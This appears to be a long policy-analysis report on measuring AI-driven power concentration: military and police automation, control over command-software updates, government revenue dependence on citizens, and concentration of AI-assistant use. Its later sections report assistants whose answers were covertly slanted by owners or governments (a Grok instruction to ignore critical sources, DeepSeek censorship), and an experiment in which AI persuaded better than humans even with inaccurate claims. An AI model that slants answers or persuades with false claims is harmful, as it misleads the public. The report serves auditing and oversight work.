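An army's overall level of automation is a poor guide to the risk of a coup. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If machines made up 5 per cent of an army and all of them guarded the capital, they could matter more than a much larger fleet of drones in the Pacific. Police forces also matter because they are already in the cities and have legal authority over residents. Forces meant for use abroad can also be used at home. In June 2025 President Trump sent marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles, and small drones are easier to move than marines.

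Command software gives tasks to many machines, often from different makers, so buying drones from five companies does not spread control if one program directs them all. The authority to update that program may matter even more. In the example above, an overnight update could turn fixed controls into transferable ones, and the number of people needed to clear the square would fall from 14 to 2 without any purchases or dismissals. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That rule would have to cover whoever can approve an update, as well as the commander who gives the orders. An observer would want to know how many people must sign an update, whether they all answer to the same boss, and whether a unit in the field can reject it.

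Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to bring US drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters that would start operating by October 2027. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The plan has an obvious military purpose, because separate programmes have been slow to produce cheap drones in large numbers. It would raise more concern about power concentration if the new command also controlled the software that other forces use, including any forces that operate at home.

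### Defence budgets for autonomy

Budget figures for autonomous weapons are public but easy to misread. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in the 2027 financial year. That was about 242 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before.

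Much of that increase comes from moving existing work into a new budget line. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. DefenseScoop (2026) makes a fairer comparison between the $53.6 billion requested for autonomy, drones and logistics and the $13.4 billion sought earlier for autonomous systems. On those figures spending would quadruple, though some of even that growth may come from the wider definition.

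The programme also keeps changing its name. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator, a drone programme announced in 2023, and folded it into DAWG in late 2025. In October 2026, UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reported that DAWG was joining a new task force under Special Operations Command. Tracking spending by office name would therefore show a collapse, a huge rise and perhaps another collapse, regardless of any change in the drone work itself.

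The Pentagon may also not get all the money it requests, or may be slow to use it. Only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the administration's request for the same two purposes at $75 billion. That is 5 per cent of a $1.5 trillion defence budget, while the committee's amount is about 0.6 per cent of a $1.1 trillion bill, though the two totals may not cover all the same programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises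 the Pentagon for having committed only half of the defence money in the previous reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it.

These sums don't measure how many machines the military owns. The DAWG request is for research and development, and a general told reporters that such money can buy equipment but typically not a large lot of one item. Procurement budgets usually list quantities, so they are a better source for counting drones. Neither kind of budget lists command software separately. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration's plans also include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which a count of drone spending would leave out.

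### Police drones and robots

Police departments in the United States increasingly send a drone to an emergency call before, or instead of, an officer. Flying one beyond the pilot's sight requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the number of waivers is a convenient indicator. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), published by the digital rights group EFF, reports that hundreds of departments have now obtained the necessary waiver. According to EFF figures in TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*, the FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, and more than 976 others by February 2026. By then, over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had at least one.

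The FAA made waivers quicker to get in April 2025, which explains part of the surge. A department with a waiver also may not be flying any drones, so deployments are better evidence, and a few cities have reported them. Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026) reports that Orlando's police had used their drones more than 900 times in about eight months of testing.

The useful measure for power concentration is how many officers the drones replace. Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* reports that police in Fresno, California, flew three drones to 275 calls and cleared about 20 per cent of the calls without sending anyone. A trained pilot there can run several drones at once. In Cincinnati, where 25 drones cover roughly 90 per cent of the city, dispatchers could call off an officer 21 per cent of the time, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*. The 21 per cent figure comes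 from a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. The department also moved officers from patrol to fly the drones, so it saved less labour than that figure suggests.

The calls that Cincinnati's officers skipped were mostly trivial, such as a crash where the cars had already left. The drones watch and report, but officers still make the arrests. These programmes are therefore weak evidence that using force requires fewer officers. The evidence would be much stronger if a department began to clear protests or make arrests with fewer officers per incident.

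Ground robots are harder to count. The Defense Department lists the surplus equipment it gives to police, including bomb-disposal robots, but police departments also buy their own robots, which the list leaves out. California law requires police to give notice before acquiring drones or robots and to report on them every year. A national version of that law would provide a count for the whole country.

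### Targeting and immigration enforcement

The public knows least about automated target selection. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a May 2026 Senate hearing at which Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its rules had provided for. Under Secretary Emil Michael agreed that the main directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it sets no minimum number of people. A revision that removed a required reviewer would be a publicly visible warning sign, even if all the weapons stayed secret.

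Automation is easier to track in immigration enforcement. US border agents use towers that detect and classify people and vehicles automatically, and their maker, Anduril, announced the 300th in 2024. In 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, which helps officers choose whom to deport. ICE has also more than doubled its officers and agents, from 10,000 to 22,000, the Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026. So far ICE has gained enforcement power mainly by hiring. This adds people who could refuse an order, though a leader who hires quickly can also select recruits for loyalty.

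### Secret figures and figures nobody collects

Some of the most useful information is classified, such as how many targets software proposes, how many of those an officer rejects, and who holds the permissions in a military command system. Parliamentary committees with security clearance could ask for this information without publishing it. The US federal inventories of AI uses don't include it because they exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

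Other figures are missing because no public body has to collect them. American police forces keep no common record of how many people it took to break up a demonstration, how many drones each pilot was flying, or how often an officer refused an instruction. Surveillance datasets mainly record who owns a system, and they lack these figures too.

Past refusals by security forces are better documented than current ones. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset on disloyalty during uprisings, but the data predate today's AI systems.

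### Mechanics, suppliers and the time a refusal takes

One objection to counting operators is that it leaves out most of the people automated forces depend on. Around 2011, the US Air Force estimated that keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026) reports that the 2027 request also includes money to train drone operators and build a logistics network. The Pentagon memo that Vincent describes sets a 4 December 2026 deadline for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics. Automated forces also depend on the makers of batteries, chips and radio links. A leader who dismissed officers might therefore still need a larger number of technicians.

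The objection is right about today's systems, but refusals differ in how soon they take effect. An operator who refuses stops a flight at once. A mechanic who walks out grounds the drones when they next need repair, and a chip maker's refusal may not matter for years. For a given operation, the people who count are those for whom

time until a refusal takes effect < time the operation needs

Seizing a capital may take two days. If drones can recharge themselves and go a week without repair, mechanics can't stop the seizure by refusing to work, although they could make it hard to hold power over the following year. Technicians also may not know what their machines are doing, whereas an officer in the square can see whom he is told to hit.

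Analysts should therefore count separately how many people are needed to keep a fleet flying for a day, a month and a year. The monthly number is shrinking if maintenance hours per flight hour fall, robots start to swap batteries or replace parts, or the unit holds more of its own spares. A rising number of drones per technician would also be a sign of this, provided the work had not moved to a contractor. The most direct test would be an exercise in which the maintenance crews and the suppliers' engineers are sent home and the unit records how many days the fleet keeps flying.

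## Whether governments still depend on citizens for revenue

A ruler who needed few soldiers and officials would still need money, which in most countries comes mainly from taxes on what people earn and buy. This gives the public some leverage. A government collects more when people are educated, healthy and willing to declare their earnings, so it has a reason to provide schools and courts and to listen to complaints. It has less reason to do so if it lives on rents, meaning income from controlling something scarce such as oil. Political scientists call a country with such a government a rentier state.

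*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to AI. It argues that governments serve their populations partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes on profits from AI and ignore the public with fewer consequences. This could happen without anyone planning it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar case and proposes watching for government revenue that starts to look like an oil producer's. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent.

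Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would relieve poverty but make people more dependent on the state, which would no longer rely on them for revenue.

### Measuring the citizen share

The core measure is the share of revenue that comes from ordinary people's work and spending:

citizen share = (taxes on wages + social contributions + taxes on household consumption) / total government revenue

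Suppose a country's citizen share of revenue falls from 80 per cent to 45 per cent as tax revenue from a few AI firms grows. This could happen in two very different ways.

| Revenue source | Before | AI boom, people still work | AI replaces workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 35 | 37 | 18 |
| Social contributions | 25 | 26 | 12 |
| Taxes on household consumption | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| Taxes on a few AI firms | 2 | 92 | 37 |
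| Everything else | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Citizen share | 80% | 45% | 45% |

In the boom, people pay more tax than before and are probably better off, but the government also depends on them less. If its army, police and central administration cost 30, the 20 it received from sources other than citizens before the boom could not cover them. After the boom, those sources bring in 110, or 55 in the poorer country. Analysts should therefore report revenue from these other sources next to the citizen share, as a multiple of what a government must spend to stay in power.

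The AI firms gain leverage over the government in both cases. They pay 46 per cent of the budget in the boom and 37 per cent in the poorer country, so the government would have to take a threat to move abroad seriously.

The measure also has to allow for benefits. If the people who lost their jobs live on state payments, the 15 they pay in consumption taxes is money the government gave them. Without that 15, the citizen share in the last column is 30 out of 85, or 35 per cent.

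### What oil does to democracy

Oil offers the best test of the premise because many governments have relied on it for revenue for decades. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross published a comparison of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated how a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale related to its oil exports, as a share of the economy, five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's previous score. By his estimate, relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring the state little rent, had no such effect.

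Ross also tested whether taxation explained the link between oil and weaker democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, as the theory predicts. But controlling for taxation reduced the effect of oil by only 17 per cent, and the link between taxation and democracy faded when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. Patronage and military spending also seemed to matter. Ross's tax measure has a further problem when applied to AI. It combines company and personal taxes, so a government that relied on taxes from three AI firms would look the same as one that relied on taxes from its citizens.

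Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways that no set of control variables captures. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their challenge on this problem. Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource wealth rose in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. For 18 countries they also had the share of government revenue that came from resources, which is close to the reverse of the share that came from citizens. Again, they did not find that relying on resources harmed democracy.

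Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that a country compared only with itself has no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised further and faster. From 1940 to 1980, the two groups became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil states.

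They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Most of Haber and Menaldo's two centuries of data come from before this shift.

The reply is convincing about the timing of the effect but less convincing about its size. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change happened in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it happened in 1984. The estimate depends too much on the choice of year to support a precise forecast.

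Later work supports the emphasis on revenue. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) used better government revenue data and found that changes in revenue, rather than resource income as such, drive the resource curse. It attributes much of the earlier disagreement to poor revenue data. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources makes autocracies less likely to become democratic.

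Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports no consensus that a general political resource curse exists. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's oil discovery, one of the largest in recent years, has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics.

### From oil wells to AI companies

The evidence on oil is strongest for the claim that it helps keep dictatorships from becoming democracies. Andersen and Ross note that oil income has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democracies, and most of the leading AI companies are based in a democracy. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. On this evidence, a fall in the share of government revenue that comes from citizens should cause more alarm in a country whose courts and parliament are already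 weakening.

Private companies still keep most AI profits, much as foreign companies kept most oil profits before the 1970s, when the resource curse was weak or absent. If governments began to capture AI profits, their position would be closer to that of modern oil states.

This conclusion is awkward because having the government capture AI profits is also the standard plan for sharing the gains from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI must become to fund payments to the public worth 11 per cent of the American economy. If the government captures about 15 per cent of AI profits, AI has to be roughly five to seven times as productive as today at the tasks it can automate, but if it captures 33 per cent, about 3.2 times is enough. Nayebi also finds that competition can shrink the profits available to share, so a government that relied on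 them would have a reason to protect a monopoly.

Whether capture frees a government from its citizens depends on who controls the money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats share the money when they fear revolt. AI could weaken that motive by replacing the police and soldiers who might side with protesters. Oil never replaced them, so the history of oil states probably understates the danger in this respect.

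The comparison with oil states may overstate, in one respect, the risk that AI revenue will free governments from depending on their citizens. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell much of their output to businesses and households at home. As long as those sales depend on people having money to spend, impoverishing the public would also reduce the revenue from AI.

### Revenue, wages and jobs so far

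The OECD publishes the most comparable tax data for rich countries. In its average for 2023, social contributions and personal income taxes each made up about a quarter of tax revenue, and taxes on goods and services a little under a third. These add up to a citizen share of around 80 per cent, as in the imaginary budget. Corporate income tax rose from about 9 per cent of the total in 2020 to between 11 and 12 per cent in 2022, partly because of high energy prices.

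The Government Revenue Dataset from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, covers far more countries and separates natural-resource revenue from other taxes, which makes it the best source for tracking rentier states. But it has no category for AI, so taxes on a chip designer or a model developer are counted with other corporate taxes.

In the United States, personal income and payroll taxes provided about 84 per cent of federal revenue in the 2025 financial year. Corporate tax receipts fell from $530 billion to $452 billion during an AI investment boom, partly because a new law let companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. The share of revenue from citizens can rise because the government taxes companies lightly, even as those companies grow richer, so a high share does not prove that the public has kept its economic power.

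Personal income tax also includes tax on capital gains and on shares that companies give their staff. If AI stocks rise sharply, the treasury may come to depend on a few companies' share prices while revenue from individuals still looks healthy. An analyst would need to separate these receipts from tax on ordinary wages.

Tax revenue can become highly concentrated even in a working democracy such as Ireland, where elections remain free. Three companies paid nearly half of the country's corporation tax in 2024, or about an eighth of all its tax revenue. The government also spent years in court arguing that it should not collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, until the EU's highest court ruled against it in 2024. Ireland wanted to protect its appeal to foreign investors. The share of revenue that comes from citizens would not reveal this kind of influence on its own.

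Labour's share of income should change before tax revenue does. Kulveit and colleagues cite data in which this share stays near 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. A narrower official series, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since it began in 1947. Most of that decline came before workplaces began using chatbots, so AI can explain only a small part of it.

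The earliest sign may be falling employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025, using American payroll records, that since late 2022 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. In January 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas linked the decline mainly to fewer young people finding a first job, rather than to layoffs.

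Other possible explanations are that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and that a tax change made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which makes a general downturn at technology companies a less likely cause. But firms short of money could still have stopped hiring beginners first.

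Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect on tax revenue would be too small to notice in annual data. If these young workers earned 1 per cent of all wages, losing 13 per cent of their jobs would reduce taxable wages by about 0.13 per cent.

### Governments as shareholders and partners

Direct government claims on AI companies, such as shares, are easier to see. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had provided as subsidies. The government has no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The stake brought in no regular income because Intel had suspended its dividend.

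The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. President Trump later set the share at 25 per cent for a more powerful Nvidia chip, and the government turned that share into a tariff in January 2026. If sales subject to the 25 per cent rate reached $20 billion a year, the government would receive $5 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of federal revenue.

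Neither arrangement comes close to ending Washington's dependence on taxpayers, but both set a more worrying precedent than their size suggests. They change the government's incentives, because an official who decides whether a sale endangers national security now works for an administration that earns money by approving it. The president also negotiated both deals without a new vote in Congress.

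Public ownership alone is not a bad sign. Taiwan's government has owned part of TSMC since the company's founding in 1987, the year martial law ended, and Taiwan later became a democracy. In Abu Dhabi, where the public cannot vote the rulers out, the state-backed investor MGX holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI. For each new stake or revenue share, observers should record whether the legislature approved it, whether the income goes into the ordinary budget, and whether the same officials regulate the company.

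### Late data and the AI share of GDP

The OECD's detailed breakdown of taxes runs almost two years behind; the December 2025 edition gave it for 2023. Data for poorer countries often take longer, because researchers have to combine several international sources and individual country reports.

Companies can subtract past losses and new investment from their taxable profits, so an AI developer might replace thousands of workers years before it owes much tax. The first sign in tax data would be lower revenue from taxes on wages. The US Treasury publishes a daily figure for the income and payroll taxes that employers withhold, so analysts could look for this drop within weeks, though bonuses and recessions would also affect the figure.

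Kulveit and colleagues propose a more direct measure, AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from both labour and capital. This share is hard to calculate because national accounts record who receives income, not what did the work. For example, a law firm might earn $1 million, pay its lawyers $400,000, spend $100,000 on an AI service and keep $500,000 as profit. AI's contribution is at most $100,000 if measured by what the firm paid for it. It is much more if it includes the profit the firm would not have made without AI, but estimating that profit requires guessing how the firm would have done without it.

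Falling prices make the problem worse. If competition cut the price of the AI service to $10,000, its measured share would fall by nine-tenths, even if the service had taken over more of the lawyers' work. AI could therefore do much of the work in an economy while accounting for a small part of GDP.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest other economic measures that avoid this difficulty, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Companies could calculate both from their own approval records, but no statistical office asks for these figures yet. Until one does, wages and payroll taxes are a better guide to whether governments still depend on people's work for revenue.

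## How few AI assistants people rely on for information

Citizens have leverage over a government that needs their taxes and work, but they can use it only if they know what the government is doing. More of them now ask AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, for this information. If most people rely on two or three assistants, the companies that run them could influence what a whole country believes, and so could a government that pressured those companies.

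That influence depends on reach (how many people ask an assistant), reliance (how many of them consult nothing else) and control (who can change the answers, and whether anyone would notice). Most published figures concern reach, because it is the easiest to measure.

### Users, visits and referrals

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly review by the marketing agency Momentic. Google's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users (Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). ChatGPT's lead in weekly users is probably larger than 200 million, because Google has usually counted monthly users, including people who use the app only once a month.

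Web visits allow a fairer comparison. ChatGPT received 56.6 per cent of visits to seven large assistants in October 2026, followed by Gemini with 24.7, Anthropic's Claude with 11.7, DeepSeek with 3.5, Grok with 1.9, Perplexity with 0.8 and Microsoft Copilot with 0.7. The HHI for these shares is about 3,970. In the same data, it was about 6,040 in February 2025 and 3,840 in April 2026, so the market became much less concentrated between those months and has changed little since.

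The result depends on what analysts count. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) covers clicks from chatbots to other websites, while Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports estimates of monthly users from the research firm Sensor Tower. Where a source gives only the largest shares, the table shows the range that must contain the HHI.

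| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | 76.9% | 9% | 5,990–6,090 |
| Web visits (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 3,970 |
| Monthly users (Tech Newsday) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 3,030–3,270 |

All three are far above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Clicks are the worst measure of influence, because an assistant that answered every question so fully that nobody clicked through to another site would have a share of zero.

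Shares also vary by country, which world figures don't show. This matters because a government can pressure whichever assistant its citizens use. In September ChatGPT had 68.2 per cent of British visits to the seven assistants, but in Italy Gemini was slightly ahead. DeepSeek had 73.2 per cent in China and 32.1 per cent in Russia. The Chinese figure leaves out domestic rivals such as Doubao, which are larger than DeepSeek there.

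### Counting the answers inside search

These shares leave out AI Overviews, the short generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Many people see these more often than any other AI answers, and Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports a monthly audience of over 2.5 billion people.

Gemini's 662 million monthly users made up 27.7 per cent of the total, which implies about 2.4 billion users across all assistants, counting a person once for each assistant they use. Adding the 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews brings the total to about 4.9 billion. Google's share then rises from 28 to 65 per cent, OpenAI's falls from 46 to 23 per cent, and the HHI rises to between 4,730 and 4,790. If every Gemini user also sees AI Overviews and is counted only once for Google, Google's share is 59 per cent and the HHI is between 4,230 and 4,300.

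Either way, the HHI rises by roughly 1,000 points or more and the leading company changes. The calculation gives a glance at one summary the same weight as an hour with ChatGPT, so it probably exaggerates Google's influence, though leaving search out understates it.

Google's AI Overviews appear without anyone asking for them, whereas people have to choose to open ChatGPT. Google is now merging AI Overviews, its conversational AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, so generated answers may become harder to avoid. Samsung made Gemini the assistant that opens when someone holds down the side button on a Galaxy S25. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for Gemini, but let it keep paying for default placement.

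Making an assistant the default brings in people who may not keep using it. Copilot's monthly visits in the United States roughly doubled in spring 2026, from 21.5 million to between 40 and 48 million, but about two-thirds of visitors left after one page, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT in October. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending people to Copilot. Analysts could therefore track the share of visitors who leave after one page to distinguish habitual use from visits that result from default placement.

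### How many people consult nothing else

The best evidence on reliance comes from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, though Press Gazette (2026) notes no rise in Britain or the United States. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. People who get news only from chatbots would presumably give that answer, so they should make up no more than 1 per cent of respondents.

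That ceiling applies only to what people think of as news. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a new law affects her rent, or which party would lower her taxes, may not report that as using a chatbot for news. Someone who reads an AI Overview may say she used a search engine. A better survey would ask people about the last political fact they looked up and whether they checked it anywhere else.

Between a third and a half of people in the survey who use chatbots for news say they often click through to the original source. They make up 4 per cent of all respondents in the 27 markets, where only 9 per cent use chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) contrasts the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through with the 44 per cent of users who trust AI-generated news, so the 4 per cent is easy to misread as a share of users. People may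 overstate how often they check, but the survey does not show that nearly all users accept answers unchecked.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the web browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, and in 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle.

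Nobody outside Google can say how many clicks publishers have lost in total. Several publishers report falling traffic, according to Financial Express' *Search usage hit an all-time high during FIFA World Cup*. Google replies that its AI search features send billions of clicks to websites every week. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) points out that this figure means little without a comparison with ordinary search. Google could settle the question by publishing clicks per thousand searches, with and without an AI summary.

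### How outsiders found changed answers

A company can change how its AI assistant answers political questions through the model's training, its standing instructions, the sources it searches or a filter on its output. Outsiders have documented several kinds of change, mostly because the company had left something open to inspection.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who, it said, had acted without approval. xAI has published Grok's instructions since that May, which allowed *The New York Times* to put the same political questions to Grok under successive versions. By July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved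 to the left. That month, Musk publicly objected when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day it named low birth rates instead.

An owner may influence an assistant's answers without giving it an instruction. Also in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, although no known instruction required it to. xAI explained that because the model had no opinion of its own, it had looked for the company's or Musk's views.

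Governments' demands are harder to trace. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In early 2025 users saw DeepSeek's app start to answer sensitive questions and then delete the text. Because DeepSeek lets anyone download its model, reporters at *Wired* could run it outside the app. Only some of the censorship disappeared, which suggested that the app had a filter and that the model had also learned restrictions in training.

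In February 2024, a user in India posted Gemini's answers about several leaders. According to Gemini, some experts had called Narendra Modi's policies fascist, but its answer about Donald Trump was more guarded. A minister said the answer about Modi broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. In March, Google restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election. It had already planned similar limits for the American election, so the minister's complaint may not have been the reason.

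If outsiders could not see a retrained model's reasoning or download the model, they would have none of these clues and could examine only its answers.

### Auditing the answers

Auditors write a fixed set of questions and ask every assistant each question many times, in several languages and on several dates. They use new accounts so that an assistant's memory of earlier conversations does not affect the result. Raters who do not know which assistant wrote an answer then score its accuracy, sources and political slant. To help assess slant, auditors can ask the same question about two rival politicians and compare the answers.

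Each question should be asked many times because an assistant can answer it differently on the same day. Suppose that an assistant's answers favour a government in 12 of 20 runs in March and 15 of 20 in April. The increase is 15 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −14 to 44, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 runs a month and the same percentages, the interval is 2 to 28, which excludes zero. An auditor who tracks 100 questions this way should still expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed. Comparing assistants can help explain a shift. If they all shift in the same week, the news is a more likely cause than one owner's instruction.

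*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is the largest recent audit of AI assistants' answers about news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed over 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the average for the other three was about 35 per cent.

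Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they have some interest in finding faults. A single round of tests also cannot detect a change in slant, and the answers date from 2025, before the current models. The method is still worth repeating. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists more faults to score, including refusals to answer legitimate news questions and answers that change when the question is reworded. A sudden rise in refusals about one politician, in one language only, would be worth investigating.

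### What the persuasion experiment found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades when told to, which helps indicate whether people would change their minds if somebody slanted an assistant's answers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

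AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Its advantage seems to come from how much it could say, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

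AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a tenth of a country's voters each had one such conversation, all pushing the same way, a lasting effect of 1.9 points would move average opinion by 0.19 points.

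The experiment does not show how much assistants influence people in everyday use. The researchers told the models to persuade, paid participants to hold conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax proposal chooses the question, knows a machine is answering, may stop after one reply and hears other views the same day. These differences suggest a smaller effect. But that person may ask the same assistant hundreds of questions a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They warn that the companies supplying the models could gain power by deciding which positions the models argue for, even if everyone has equal access.

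### Do assistants widen the range of sources?

Assistants may also expose people to more sources than they would otherwise see. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35 per cent of people who use chatbots for news use them to compile stories from different outlets, and 33 per cent use them to translate news into their preferred language. About a third ask chatbots to assess how reliable a source is, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. An assistant that summarises five outlets is probably an improvement for someone who reads one partisan newspaper or whose government controls the local press.

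The people who would benefit most from using chatbots for news may not be the ones using them. Among the keenest followers of news, 18 per cent use chatbots for it, compared with 7 per cent of those who get news once a day, so many users probably had several sources already. The audit's sourcing results are another reason for caution, because a list of five outlets doesn't broaden a reader's view if the answer misreports what they wrote.

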